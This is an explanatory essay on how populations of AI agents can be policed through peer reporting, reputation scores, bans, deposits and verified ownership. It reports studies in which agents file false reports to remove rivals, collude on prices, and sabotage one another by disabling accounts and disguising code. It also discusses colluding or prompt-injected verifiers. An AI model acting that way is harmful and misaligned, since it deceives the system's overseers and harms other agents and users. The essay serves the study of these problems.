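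- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds at most 3,000 fish, and each can take up to 100 a round. The stock grows by at most 225 fish a round, so 20 agents can take only about 11 each without running it down. If it falls below 100, the fishery closes for good. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code of conduct, call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

Any agent can report any other and give a reason in its own words. A removed agent stays out for the rest of the run. The three environments differ in how much agents can see of each other. Fishers see everyone's catch, marketers see only the 4, 8 or 16 most popular advertisements, and each chatbot sees only its last opponent's answer.

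### Making bad agents and judging them

The researchers made some of the bad agents by further training (fine-tuning) a Qwen3 model on a small set of examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely ("emergent misalignment"). The examples did not teach the agents to misuse reports.

Other bad agents got their instructions from a prompt. One prompt told them to win at all costs, without mentioning enforcement. Another added a hint that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and a third explicitly told them to use false reports to do this. There were one fine-tuned and three prompted versions in each of three environments, for a total of 12 settings.

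After each run, GPT-5 Mini read every agent's actions and reasoning and marked as guilty any agent that had clearly broken a rule at least once. The results depend on these marks, not on whether the researchers had meant an agent to be good. GPT-5 Mini missed between a fifth and a quarter of the rule-breakers that a stronger judge found. The stronger judge found violations by 335 of 480 fishers. If half of the 480 were meant to be bad, at least 95 of those meant to be good also broke a rule.

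### When any report removes its target

Under the simplest mechanism, called Naive, a single report removes the reported agent. The fine-tuned agents abused it in marketing and in the chatbot environment, where they filed more false reports than accurate ones. One reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition".

Ye and Steinhardt score a mechanism by plotting its true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the run goes on. Random removal would give a straight diagonal because it removes harmful and harmless agents at the same rate. The score, "normalized AUC" (area under the curve), is the area under the mechanism's curve divided by the area under the diagonal over the same range of false-positive rates.

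Suppose a mechanism steadily removes rule-breakers at three times the rate of compliant agents, and ends with 90% of rule-breakers and 30% of compliant agents removed. The area under its curve is ½ × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135, and the area under the diagonal is ½ × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, so the score is 3. A mechanism that ended at 3% and 1% would also score 3, while leaving almost all the rule-breakers in place. A high score therefore shows that a mechanism is selective, but is little evidence of how much harm it stops.

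Against fine-tuned agents, Naive scored 1.33 in marketing and 1.10 in the chatbot environment, so it removed good agents about as fast as bad ones. It scored 3.14 in the fishery because even the bad agents mostly filed accurate reports there.

The fishery probably differs because every catch is public. An agent that wants to remove a rival can easily find a greedy one, and removing the greediest fisher also leaves the most fish for everyone else. In marketing, the agents compete for the same 64 users' attention, so they benefit from removing any popular rival, guilty or not. But the fishery was safer only with fine-tuned agents. With prompted agents, Naive scored between 0.81 and 0.97 there, slightly worse than random.

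Agents built on GPT-OSS-120B abused reports in much the same way, so the problem isn't limited to one model. Doubling the fine-tuning examples from 10,000 to 20,000 led to more false reports, while changing the population size made no clear difference.

The chatbot results need some caution, though, because the agents' instructions may have suggested using reports to climb the leaderboard. In early trials the chatbots rarely thought about reporting, so the researchers added a line asking every agent to consider both how to improve its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent had broken a rule.

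### Four repairs

Checked adds a verifier, a very small language model called Qwen3-0.6B, which reads the rules, the reporter's reason and the target's actions over the last three rounds. Checked removes the target only if the verifier is certain of a violation. It scored at least as well as Naive in all 12 settings. However, every report takes computing time to verify, and an agent whose false report fails can try again in the next round without penalty.

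Backfire deals with this by removing the reporter whenever the verifier rejects a report. But it doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from lies, so an honest agent can be removed because of a single error, either its own or the verifier's.

RepVote is more forgiving. It gives each agent a reputation based on how its past reports turned out. If the verifier has upheld *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, the agent's reputation is

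(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the verifier examines the case once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger an examination, while it takes several from agents with poor records. Filing a false report lowers an agent's reputation but never gets it removed.

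RepVote's weakness is that agents can offset false reports with true ones. An agent that files two valid reports for every false one can keep its reputation at 2/3 indefinitely.

EscRepVote makes this much harder by replacing *f* in the formula with 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*). The first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. For an agent with three valid reports and two false ones, the reputations are:

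- RepVote: (2 + 3)/(3 + 3 + 2) = 5/8 = 0.625
- a fixed threefold penalty: 5/(3 + 3 + 6) = 5/12 ≈ 0.417
- EscRepVote: 5/(3 + 3 + 9) = 5/15 ≈ 0.333

Under the fixed penalty alone, an agent could still lie indefinitely by filing six valid reports for each false one. With escalation, the number of valid reports needed to offset each false one keeps rising. If an agent files 100 reports and wants to keep a newcomer's reputation, it can include 33 false ones under RepVote, 14 under the fixed penalty and only 5 under EscRepVote.

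Escalation also eventually lowers honest reporters' reputations, although 15 rounds is probably too short for this to matter. Suppose the verifier upholds nine in ten of an honest agent's reports. After 100 reports, the agent's reputation is 92/(93 + 165), or about 0.36. After 1,000, it is below 0.06. A system that ran for months would need a way for old mistakes to expire.

### Missed offenders and innocent members removed

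No mechanism did best everywhere. The normalized AUC scores below are for the fine-tuned agents and for those with explicit instructions to abuse reports.

| Setting | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
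| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Backfire came first in five, more than any other mechanism, but it also had the lowest score, 0.72 against fine-tuned chatbots, where it removed compliant agents faster than rule-breakers.

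Backfire works well against agents that lie constantly, because every lie the verifier spots removes the liar. When the bad agents lie less, honest mistakes and verifier errors account for more of the removals. In marketing, against agents told only to win at all costs, Backfire removed as large a share of rule-breakers as EscRepVote did, but about twice the share of compliant agents.

Ye and Steinhardt therefore recommend EscRepVote to designers who don't know what kind of bad agent to expect. That seems right, although small differences between the scores may be noise. EscRepVote scored 2.76 against fine-tuned marketers in the main experiment, but 3.40 when they ran the same setting with four seeds instead of eight. It also removed rule-breakers more slowly than Backfire in some settings, and it used less verifier compute than Checked in only 8 of the 12 settings.

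None of the five mechanisms can catch an offence that nobody reports. Reporting was voluntary and agents rarely did it, so many violations may have gone unreported. The researchers suggest requiring each agent to review another agent, chosen at random, every few rounds.

These scores would also look worse in a population with few offenders. EscRepVote's score of 2.39 against fine-tuned chatbots means, roughly, that it removed rule-breakers 2.4 times as fast as compliant agents. At that ratio, about 70% of the agents it removes would be rule-breakers if half the population broke the rules, but only about 7% would be if three agents in 100 did. The real share would probably be higher than 7%, because fewer bad agents would file fewer false reports, but the experiment did not include such a population.

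### Why a half-bad population did not take over

It is impressive that any mechanism did better than chance when half the agents were bad, well above the usual one-third limit for Byzantine faults. EscRepVote could do so because the number of accusers doesn't decide the verdict. One report from a newcomer gets a case examined, but even fifty can't convict anyone unless the verifier agrees. The agents therefore had no vote to capture, whereas Sun's side captured the vote on Steem.

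This makes the experiment a test of peer reporting under an outside judge, which the population could not choose or overrule.

The bad agents also seldom coordinated. Each was trying to win for itself, so other bad agents were as much its rivals as the good agents were. Some sent private messages asking others to report a third agent or proposing to overfish in secret, but Ye and Steinhardt describe such hostile messages as occasional.

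The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents would lie less if they understood the penalties. EscRepVote and Backfire did better than Naive mainly by filtering reports or removing the agents that made them. Agents could see only the last five completed rounds and a list of banned agents. They weren't told who had reported whom, and their shared instructions mentioned no penalty for false reports.

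### What a coordinated bloc could do

Ye and Steinhardt did not test a coordinated attack, so what follows is inference from their rules. The simplest strategy for colluders would be not to report one another. If 16 of 32 chatbots collude, 15 of the 31 opponents a colluder might face are allies, so in almost half its matches the only agent that sees its answer will not report it. This would work less well in the fishery, where every honest agent can see every catch.

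Colluders could also split the false reports among themselves, because the escalating penalty applies to each agent separately. After ten false reports, a single agent needs 330 valid ones to get back to a newcomer's reputation. If ten agents file one false report each, they need only six valid ones apiece, or 60 in total. They could file these by joining in whenever someone accuses a genuine offender outside the bloc. The reputations of agents who report the same target are also added together, so two agents that have each fallen to 1/3 can still get a case examined.

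People already organise reporting in this way. Zhao and Chen (2023), in *Let's report our rivals*, studied 230 accounts that coordinate celebrities' fans on the Chinese social network Weibo. Fans sent in posts they disliked. The account published a list of links with instructions on which reason to give, and fans commented once they had reported the posts. The instructions favoured vague reasons such as "harmful information", which are hard to disprove. Some fan groups expelled members who did not take part. The fans interviewed admitted that they had stopped caring much about what they were reporting.

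At their peak, the 230 accounts may have generated over 70 million reports in a month, an estimate based on counts of links and comments. Posts that later became inaccessible had attracted slightly more reporters on average. The success rate also appeared to fall over the years. This could mean Weibo got better at ignoring the campaigns, but the researchers did not check their random sample of links until 2021, so older posts had had more time to disappear for other reasons.

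Colluders can also inflate their own reputations. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "collusive boosting" and distinguishes it from "collusive slandering" of a rival. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found boosting already happening among AI agents in ERC-8004, a live blockchain registry where coordinated groups mass-produce reviews. EscRepVote is better protected than a review system, because an agent gains reputation only when the verifier upholds its reports.

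### Could the members judge instead?

A population could let its own members judge the reports instead of relying on an outside verifier. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (2017), Alechina, Halpern and colleagues designed a mechanism for this with communities such as Wikipedia in mind. It picks a small committee at random to judge each contribution and accepts it only if more than half the committee approves.

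Members earn or lose tokens according to whether the rest of the committee agrees with them, and they need tokens to post their own contributions. A member that accuses another pays the accused a token if the others don't support the accusation, and receives a payment if they do. The payment is set so that accusing without looking loses tokens on average. If each member of a committee of ten independently makes a mistake one time in ten, a majority will be wrong in fewer than one case in 2,000.

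Alechina and colleagues present the mechanism as robust to collusion among the monitors, but they assume that most members want the rules enforced. Their proof also allows other stable outcomes, such as one where every monitor approves everything. A large bloc could outvote the honest members of many committees. The table gives the chance of this for committees of ten drawn from 100 agents, assuming the honest members always judge correctly.

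| Colluders among 100 agents | Can save a bad contribution (6 of 10 seats) | Can block a good contribution (5 of 10 seats) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 14% |
| 50 | 37% | 63% |
| 60 | 64% | 85% |

Blocking is easier because a tied committee rejects the contribution. Thirty colluders would therefore be a nuisance, but fifty could block most honest contributions. Half the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's population were bad, and they would probably have overwhelmed such committees if they had worked together. They could not have overwhelmed a separate verifier unless they found a way to manipulate it.

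### If the verifier is the target

Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could attack the verifier directly, but they did not test this. Such an attack is possible because the verifier reads text written by both the accuser and the accused. A bad agent could hide instructions to the verifier in an advertisement, or learn which reasons it tends to accept. Ye and Steinhardt also used a far smaller model for the verifier than for the agents it judged, because a large one would cost too much at scale. If an agent in a bloc found a weakness, it could share the discovery with the other members instead of exploiting it alone.

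A captured verifier would turn the reputation system against honest agents. Suppose it rejects every report against the bloc and upholds every report the bloc files. An honest agent that files two true reports against colluders falls to 2/(3 + 9), or about 0.17. A colluder that files two false reports rises to 4/5, or 0.8. The escalating penalty, which protects honest agents when the verifier is reliable, would silence them faster. Backfire would be worse, since it would remove every honest agent that reported a colluder.

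A verifier may also start colluding without an attack if it is an agent with its own rewards. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents assigned to check others' work began to accept faulty work when a reward favoured acceptance and the rules were impossible to satisfy. Replacing a flagged agent was not enough while the incentive remained, because the other agents kept the habit and collusion resumed after the newcomer joined.

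Changing the conditions worked better. Once the agents learned that workers could send complete raw logs, the checkers read these logs and accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The result comes from a single game, but it suggests that an operator who suspects a verifier should check its rewards and the evidence it receives before replacing it with another model.

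## Bans and deposits where agents can return under a new name

Even a perfect verifier is little use against an offender who can open another account. Starting with bans that nobody evades makes it easier to see how much this matters.

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, simulated a social network with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones. The malicious agents spread false news in one version and promoted fraudulent sellers in the other. They could recognise one another's posts and share notes on what had worked.

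To test bans, the researchers divided the 1,000 agents into ten groups. Every ten time steps, GPT-4 examined the agents' behaviour, especially the content they promoted, and judged which ones were malicious without input from the other agents. The system then removed the agents judged malicious.

The surviving malicious agents noticed the bans and began to behave more like ordinary users, so the detector's recall (the share of malicious agents it caught) gradually fell. Its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that were right, fell from about 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth. For comparison, when one agent in ten is malicious, a detector that cleared everybody would be 90% accurate. Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the mistakes were innocent agents flagged as malicious.

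Bans worked better than "pre-bunking" (giving ordinary agents factual material in advance) but worse than warning labels, which slowed the spread of false news and stopped the fraudulent sellers' profits from growing. The comparison favours the labels, however, because the researchers labelled every malicious post without error, while the bans relied on a detector that made mistakes.

Removing a few agents may also do little to a group like this. Groups without a leader did more harm than groups with one, and a leaderless group has no obvious agent to remove first. Spreading the same number of initial posts over more malicious agents increased the group's reach, although each extra agent added less than the one before.

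Bans worked better in a simulation of financial scams by some of the same researchers. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put ten scammers among 100 ordinary agents. Without countermeasures, the scammers defrauded 15% of the ordinary agents. Warnings reduced this to 10% and bans to 3%. The detector caught about three quarters of the scammers and removed no innocent agents, even though it had access only to public activity and the scams ended in private messages.

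Encouraging ordinary agents to warn one another worked about as well as bans, reducing the share of victims to 2% when every ordinary agent took part. Warnings may be more durable than bans, because a warning about a type of scam is still useful when the scammer returns under another name. Neither study describes a removed agent coming back, so their results for bans are probably a best case.

### What a ban costs an offender

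Suppose a banned seller can open a new account for a fee *k*. Let *V* be what the old account would have earned from now on, and *N* what the new one will earn. The seller loses *V* but gets *N* − *k* back, so the ban costs it

*L* = *V* − (*N* − *k*) = *k* + (*V* − *N*).

The second term, *V* − *N*, is the income the seller loses while buyers learn to trust the new account. A seller would quit instead only if that cost less, so a ban can cost at most *L*. If the ban is the only penalty, it deters an offence only when *pL* > *g*, where, as before, *p* is the chance of detection and *g* is the gain.

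In the marketplace, a fraud earned 10 and one in five was detected. Suppose an established seller earns 8 a round, while a new account costs 1 to open and earns only 2 a round for its first 20 rounds. A ban then costs the established seller 1 + 20 × (8 − 2) = 121. The expected loss from one fraud is 0.2 × 121 = 24.2, which is more than the 10 it earns, so the ban deters it.

Another operator opens accounts only to commit fraud. Buyers are wary of new accounts, so each fraud earns only 3, but a ban costs this operator only 1, the price of the next account. Even if the marketplace caught every fraud, the operator would still make 2 each time. At the current detection rate of 0.2, an account would have to cost more than 3/0.2 = 15 to deter this operator, which is more than seven rounds' income for an honest newcomer.

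One operator can use both kinds of account. The thirty colluding sellers could keep a few trusted accounts clean, use them to praise the others, and commit the fraud through accounts they expect to lose.

A ban can help even if it deters nobody, because it keeps the offender out for a while. If a fraudulent account lasts five rounds on average, as before, and replacing it takes one round, the operator is active for five rounds in every six. A 20-round waiting period would reduce this to one round in five, but honest newcomers would have to wait too, and the operator could avoid the wait by registering spare accounts in advance.

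### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

The established seller in the example would still commit a fraud worth more than 24.2, and its good reputation may bring in the business that makes such a fraud possible. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Tempting the Agent*.

The model describes an agent by two state variables, each between 0 and 1: reputation level *F*, which reflects how good its ratings are, and maturity *M*, which reflects how much evidence supports them. An agent with perfect ratings from only three customers has a high *F* but a low *M*. The agent's volume of business *v* rises with both, and in the numerical examples *v* = √(*FM*). With *F* = 0.81, an agent gets 90% of the maximum business if *M* = 1, but only 18% if *M* = 0.04.

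In each round the agent either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee *f* per unit of business. Cheating earns a larger amount *θ* per unit, but the agent must then pay *k* to re-enter and starts again with almost no reputation. The agent values income in the next round at only *β* times the same income now.

The comparison is simplest when reputation changes very slowly. Working honestly forever is then worth *fv*/(1 − *β*), while cheating is worth *θv* − *k* plus the small amount the new identity will earn. The baseline values are *f* = 0.06 and *θ* = 0.7. If the maximum business is 100 a round, re-entry costs 5 and a new identity attracts business of 1. The table uses *β* = 0.9. In the last row, the agent has also deposited a stake, which costs it 3% a round because the money can't be used elsewhere.

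| Business per round | Stake | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| 100 | None | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 57.0 | 55.5 |

Without a stake, the small agent stays honest and the fully trusted one cheats, because cheating pays more than honesty once an agent's business exceeds about 45. Each extra unit of business adds *θ* = 0.7 to the proceeds of cheating but only *f*/(1 − *β*) = 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 to the value of honesty. The temptation to cheat therefore grows with reputation whenever *θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*).

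Reputation alone is enough to keep the agent honest if it cares more about the future. With *β* = 0.95, each unit of business adds 1.2 to the value of honesty, and the agent stays honest however much business it has. But if re-entry is free, an agent with less than about 27 in business does better by cheating, and keeps cheating under one new name after another.

Gatta and colleagues note that *β* is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, because the next payment comes sooner. By the same reasoning, an agent whose operator plans to shut it down next week has little reason to protect its reputation.

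In the model, bans also appear to deter some cheating that bad reviews alone would not. An agent that keeps its old identity after cheating keeps part of its track record, so it loses less than one that has to start again. When the researchers solved the full model numerically, forcing agents to start again generally left fewer situations in which agents gained by cheating.

### What a deposit adds, and what it costs honest agents

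In the last row of the table, a stake of 10 keeps the fully trusted agent honest, although the agent could steal 70. The stake can be this small because the agent would also lose its future business. If the agent cared only about the current round, the stake would have to be about 61.

Deposits matter most for disposable accounts, which have no reputation to lose. In the marketplace example, an entry fee had to exceed 15 to deter the operator who opened accounts only to commit fraud. With the existing fee of 1, a deposit of just over 14 would also deter this operator, and honest sellers would get the deposit back when they left.

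The model assumes that a cheater always loses its stake, so it understates the deposit a real market would need. For AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang assume that the system detects about 80% of offences and takes a third of the stake, so the stake has to be about 3.8 times the gain from cheating. They also suggest a registration stake of 10% of a project's value for every identity, so that an attacker with ten identities would have to lock up the project's full value. But locking up money costs far less than losing it, and an attacker that escapes detection may recover the whole sum.

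Honest agents bear the same cost but don't stand to gain from fraud. At 3% a round, a stake of 61 would cost the fully trusted agent about 1.8 a round, nearly a third of its fee income of 6.

A larger stake can also lower the quality of honest work. Good work improves an agent's ratings and brings in more business, but more business requires a larger deposit, so the agent has less reason to make the effort. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can even make cheating relatively more attractive to a well-established agent. In the simplified case, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the cost of locking up the deposit stays below the fee.

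Gatta and colleagues favour the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Paying interest on deposits, or accepting assets that have few other uses, would make the stake less of a burden. This is sensible advice, but the right amount depends on *θ* and *β*, which whoever runs the market would have to estimate for agents they know little about. The model is purely theoretical and doesn't cover fake ratings.

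### Identity, reputation and escrow on Ethereum

Fake ratings are a serious problem in ERC-8004, the live system mentioned earlier. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026, and developers have also deployed it on other networks. It has separate registries for agents' identities, customers' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. A separate payment system, x402, lets agents pay for data and other services over the web.

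ERC-8183, a draft standard proposed in February 2026, defines an escrow process in which the client deposits the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the agent or refund the client. Escrow reduces what a cheating agent can gain rather than increasing what it can lose, so it works even if the agent has a new identity. However, it depends on an honest evaluator and protects only the payment. An agent could do the work, collect the money and then leak the client's data.

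ERC-8004 has many registrations but far fewer working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined more than 170,000 registrations on three networks up to 13 May 2026.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
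| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks by August. Comparing this count with the one from May doesn't measure growth, because the two studies used different data. On Ethereum and Base, the August count is lower than the May count.

Jin and colleagues also found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth about $639,000 in total. The average payment was 5.5 cents, so a cheat would need many victims or an unusually large job to make much money.

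These figures suggest that both parts of the re-entry cost are very small. Operators can create identities in bulk (one transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents), and they can fake a reputation for a few cents instead of spending months earning one. Most offenders would therefore lose almost nothing from a ban.

An operator can also sell an agent's reputation, because an ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token and its feedback goes with it. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) proposes a non-transferable token that would serve as both identity and stake. An agent would lose part of its stake for misconduct, and repeat offenders would face a temporary ban. Chaffer describes the proposal as purely theoretical. A buyer could still take over the agent by buying the company that owns it, which is how Sun got control of Steemit's coins.

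*AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score does not limit how much money a buyer may risk. The paper instead uses a trust network in which agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. If honest agents extend a total trust of 50 to a group of accounts, the total stays at 50 even if 1,000 fake accounts join the group. This looks more promising than trying to identify every fake, although an honest newcomer would first have to find somebody willing to trust it.

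There is hardly any evidence on slashing AI agents. ERC-8004's registry for independent checks, the part meant for work backed by stakes, was not running on any of the three networks by mid-May 2026. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes it as "not yet meaningfully populated". So no agent could have lost a stake through it by then, and it is unclear whether any has since.

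Even when the registry is in use, slashing may not punish the agent that did the work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes linking a check to the stake of the validator that performed it. Slashing that stake would punish a dishonest validator, but a dishonest agent selling its work could still leave unpunished. The best evidence on slashing still comes from Ethereum's validators, whose offences leave signed proof.

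### Banning the owner instead of the agent

The most direct solution is to tie every agent to a verified owner, as DeepMind's market would. Reid and colleagues point out that a reputation system could then exclude praise from identities that share an owner.

Verification would raise both parts of the re-entry cost. Obtaining another legal identity is much harder than opening another account, and a ban on the owner of thirty sellers would end the income from all thirty. Committing fraud through a disposable account would therefore put the owner's trusted accounts at risk. People could still use front companies or stolen documents to conceal their identity, but they would have to pay for new ones each time.

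There is no comparable way to verify the agents themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that systems for proving that a human is unique rely on biometrics or social connections, whereas anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. It suggests using fingerprints of the underlying model, statements from operators or deposits as evidence of uniqueness, but no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. A developer could also get around fingerprints, as discussed earlier, by slightly altering a banned model and redeploying it.

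*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an identity should combine the operator, the software version, the wallet, the permitted tasks and the agent's past behaviour. A market could then ban a fraudulent operator even if it switches software, or ban a software version with a dangerous bug for every operator.

Identifying owners could greatly reduce their privacy. If a public blockchain linked agents to named owners, competitors could study everything an owner's agents had bought and sold, and nobody could delete the record. A registrar could reduce this problem by publishing a code for each owner and revealing the name only after a serious offence. Other agents could still see that thirty sellers shared an owner. However, the code would also let them piece together the owner's business, and one leak from the registrar could reveal every owner's name.

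Verification would also make these markets less open. The registrar would have to choose which documents to accept, and the requirement would exclude people who lack them or have good reasons to stay anonymous. A government could also press the registrar to reject its critics. Much of the appeal of an open blockchain is that it has no such gatekeeper. *Toward Web 4.0* treats identification without a single central registrar as an unsolved problem.

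Banning owners can also be unfair, because a company with thousands of agents could lose its whole business over a bug in one of them. Owner-wide bans therefore make more sense for deliberate fraud than for accidents, so somebody has to judge whether the harm was intended.

Requiring verified owners seems worthwhile where a single offence can do serious damage, but not for every five-cent purchase. A market could let unverified agents take very small jobs, or larger ones with a full deposit, and require verified owners for the rest. The job size limit for agents with neither a deposit nor a verified owner would have to be very low. In the marketplace, where a new account costs 1 and one fraud in five is detected, disposable accounts become profitable once a fraud can earn more than 0.2.

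## Correction without sanctions: Moltbook and experiments with groups of agents

Owner checks, deposits and bans all need somebody with the power to impose them. Agents without that power can try to correct one another by objecting, warning others or refusing to help. If this worked, a population would have some protection even in an open environment with no authority.

The largest test so far of correction without sanctions happened on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Much like Reddit users, the agents post, comment and vote in forums, which are called "submolts". They run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes each agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to write. An agent that dislikes a post can reply or vote it down, but neither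 stops the author from posting again.

### Do agents object to risky instructions?

*Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examines whether posts that tell other agents to do things attract more objections. It uses an archive of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents.

A post's "directive intensity" was the number of its phrases that matched a list of 38 patterns, capped at ten. Of these patterns, 23 cover instructions in general and 15 cover sensitive actions such as executing code. About 18% of posts matched at least one pattern. Fixed rules sorted every comment as affirming, corrective, adverse or neutral. A corrective comment discourages the proposed action or warns against it.

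More directive posts attracted more corrective replies, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in directive intensity raised the odds that a reply was corrective by 13.6% (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 23.7%). If 10% of the replies to one post were corrective, about 11.2% would be corrective for a post one standard deviation more directive.

Two other studies had similar findings. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions drew more objections than other posts, but it used the same archive, so it is not independent confirmation. *MoltNet* (2026) found that posts about minting tokens overran some submolts. Another 60 submolts discussed these posts without being overrun, and half of those complained about them.

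It is harder to say what the agents were objecting to. Directive intensity measures the form of a post, not whether it is harmful, so "run this command to back up your files" could score the same as an instruction to run one that steals passwords. Longer posts also have more chances to match a pattern and contain more to disagree with, which could produce the same result even if agents ignored risk. The archive has no record of what agents did with their tools, so it cannot show whether any agent followed an instruction or decided against it after reading a warning. It may also be missing many replies, since it has about one comment for every seven posts, while Li's larger collection has about two per post.

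### From a corrective reply to a correction

An objection corrects an agent only if the agent then behaves differently. Manik and Wang checked for a change in behavior in three ways, and none gives good evidence of one.

They first compared the comments in each thread during the 12 hours before and after its first corrective reply. In 32 threads, the median directive intensity fell by 0.225 (the mean fell by 0.182, with a confidence interval that just includes zero). But they had picked these threads because somebody had used directive language before the reply. Threads picked this way tend to look calmer afterwards even without a correction, just as the day after an unusually wet day is usually drier. Across all the threads they could compare, the median change was close to zero.

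They also compared threads that received an early correction with similar threads that didn't. The differences were small and depended on the definition of "early".

In their most relevant check, Manik and Wang compared each agent's next 5, 10 or 20 contributions after a corrective reply with everything else it wrote. The agents became slightly less directive, but the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study therefore shows that agents object to one another, but leaves open whether the objections change the behavior of the agents that receive them.

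*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether Moltbook agents learn from votes. It took ten consecutive posts by an agent, identified the most and least popular 30%, and measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved closer to the popular ones. They moved no more than they would have if the votes had been shuffled at random. The measure covers subject matter and wording, so it could miss an agent that kept writing about the same topic but dropped a dangerous instruction. Still, agents that don't respond to votes are unlikely to respond much to criticism.

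### How much of Moltbook was people

People could and did post on Moltbook, although Manik and Wang call it "purely synthetic". The security company Wiz found the site's database open to the public, and its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, counted only 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. Anyone could register agents in bulk or post while posing as an agent. Wiz's Gal Nagli described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

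Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent left alone should post at regular intervals, because OpenClaw wakes it on a schedule, while a person will prompt it at irregular times. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

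These percentages are rough estimates. Li's main check on the method uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which people had to log their agents in again. Irregular agents dominated the first six hours after the restart, as expected if people were running them. But Li also attributes a rise in regular posting over the next few days to autonomous agents needing no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the first explanation. A regular schedule also doesn't rule out human influence, because a person could have told the agent in advance what to write.

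Some of the corrective replies may therefore have come from people, or from agents whose owners had told them to be cautious. One owner could run both the agent that posted an instruction and the agent that objected to it.

The clearest abuse on the site was probably the work of people too. Four accounts wrote about a third of all the comments in Li's early data, almost all of them on 5 February, and often commented on the same post within seconds of one another. The accounts then nearly disappeared. Li credits an intervention by the platform, but because the commenting was so concentrated in one day, whoever ran the accounts may have just finished. Under either explanation, the other agents' objections did not stop the abuse.

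Moltbook does well on only one of the five questions asked of every mechanism so far. Its posts were public, so everyone could see an offence. The agents had no agreed definition of an offence and nobody to decide whether one had happened. They could respond only by replying or voting, so even an author condemned by every reader could post again at once.

### Claude agents in a price game and a turf war

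Laboratory experiments avoid the uncertainty about who is writing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports several such experiments with groups of Claude agents.

In the price game, three to eight sellers bought the same product at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. This is called a Bertrand market, where sellers choose prices rather than quantities, unlike in the Cournot market described earlier. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round three they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic describes no agent that refused to collude or reported the others.

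The agents also matched one another's prices to the penny when they could communicate only through a public list of prices. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but the matching alone doesn't prove it, because identical sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to what they paid. The evidence would be stronger with figures for how far prices stayed above wholesale, or with a forced price cut like the one in Tran and Yu's test.

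In the sabotage experiment, three copies of the same model worked on one program. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

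- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all of them agreed to a solution.
- **Unsettled:** the fight was still going when time ran out.

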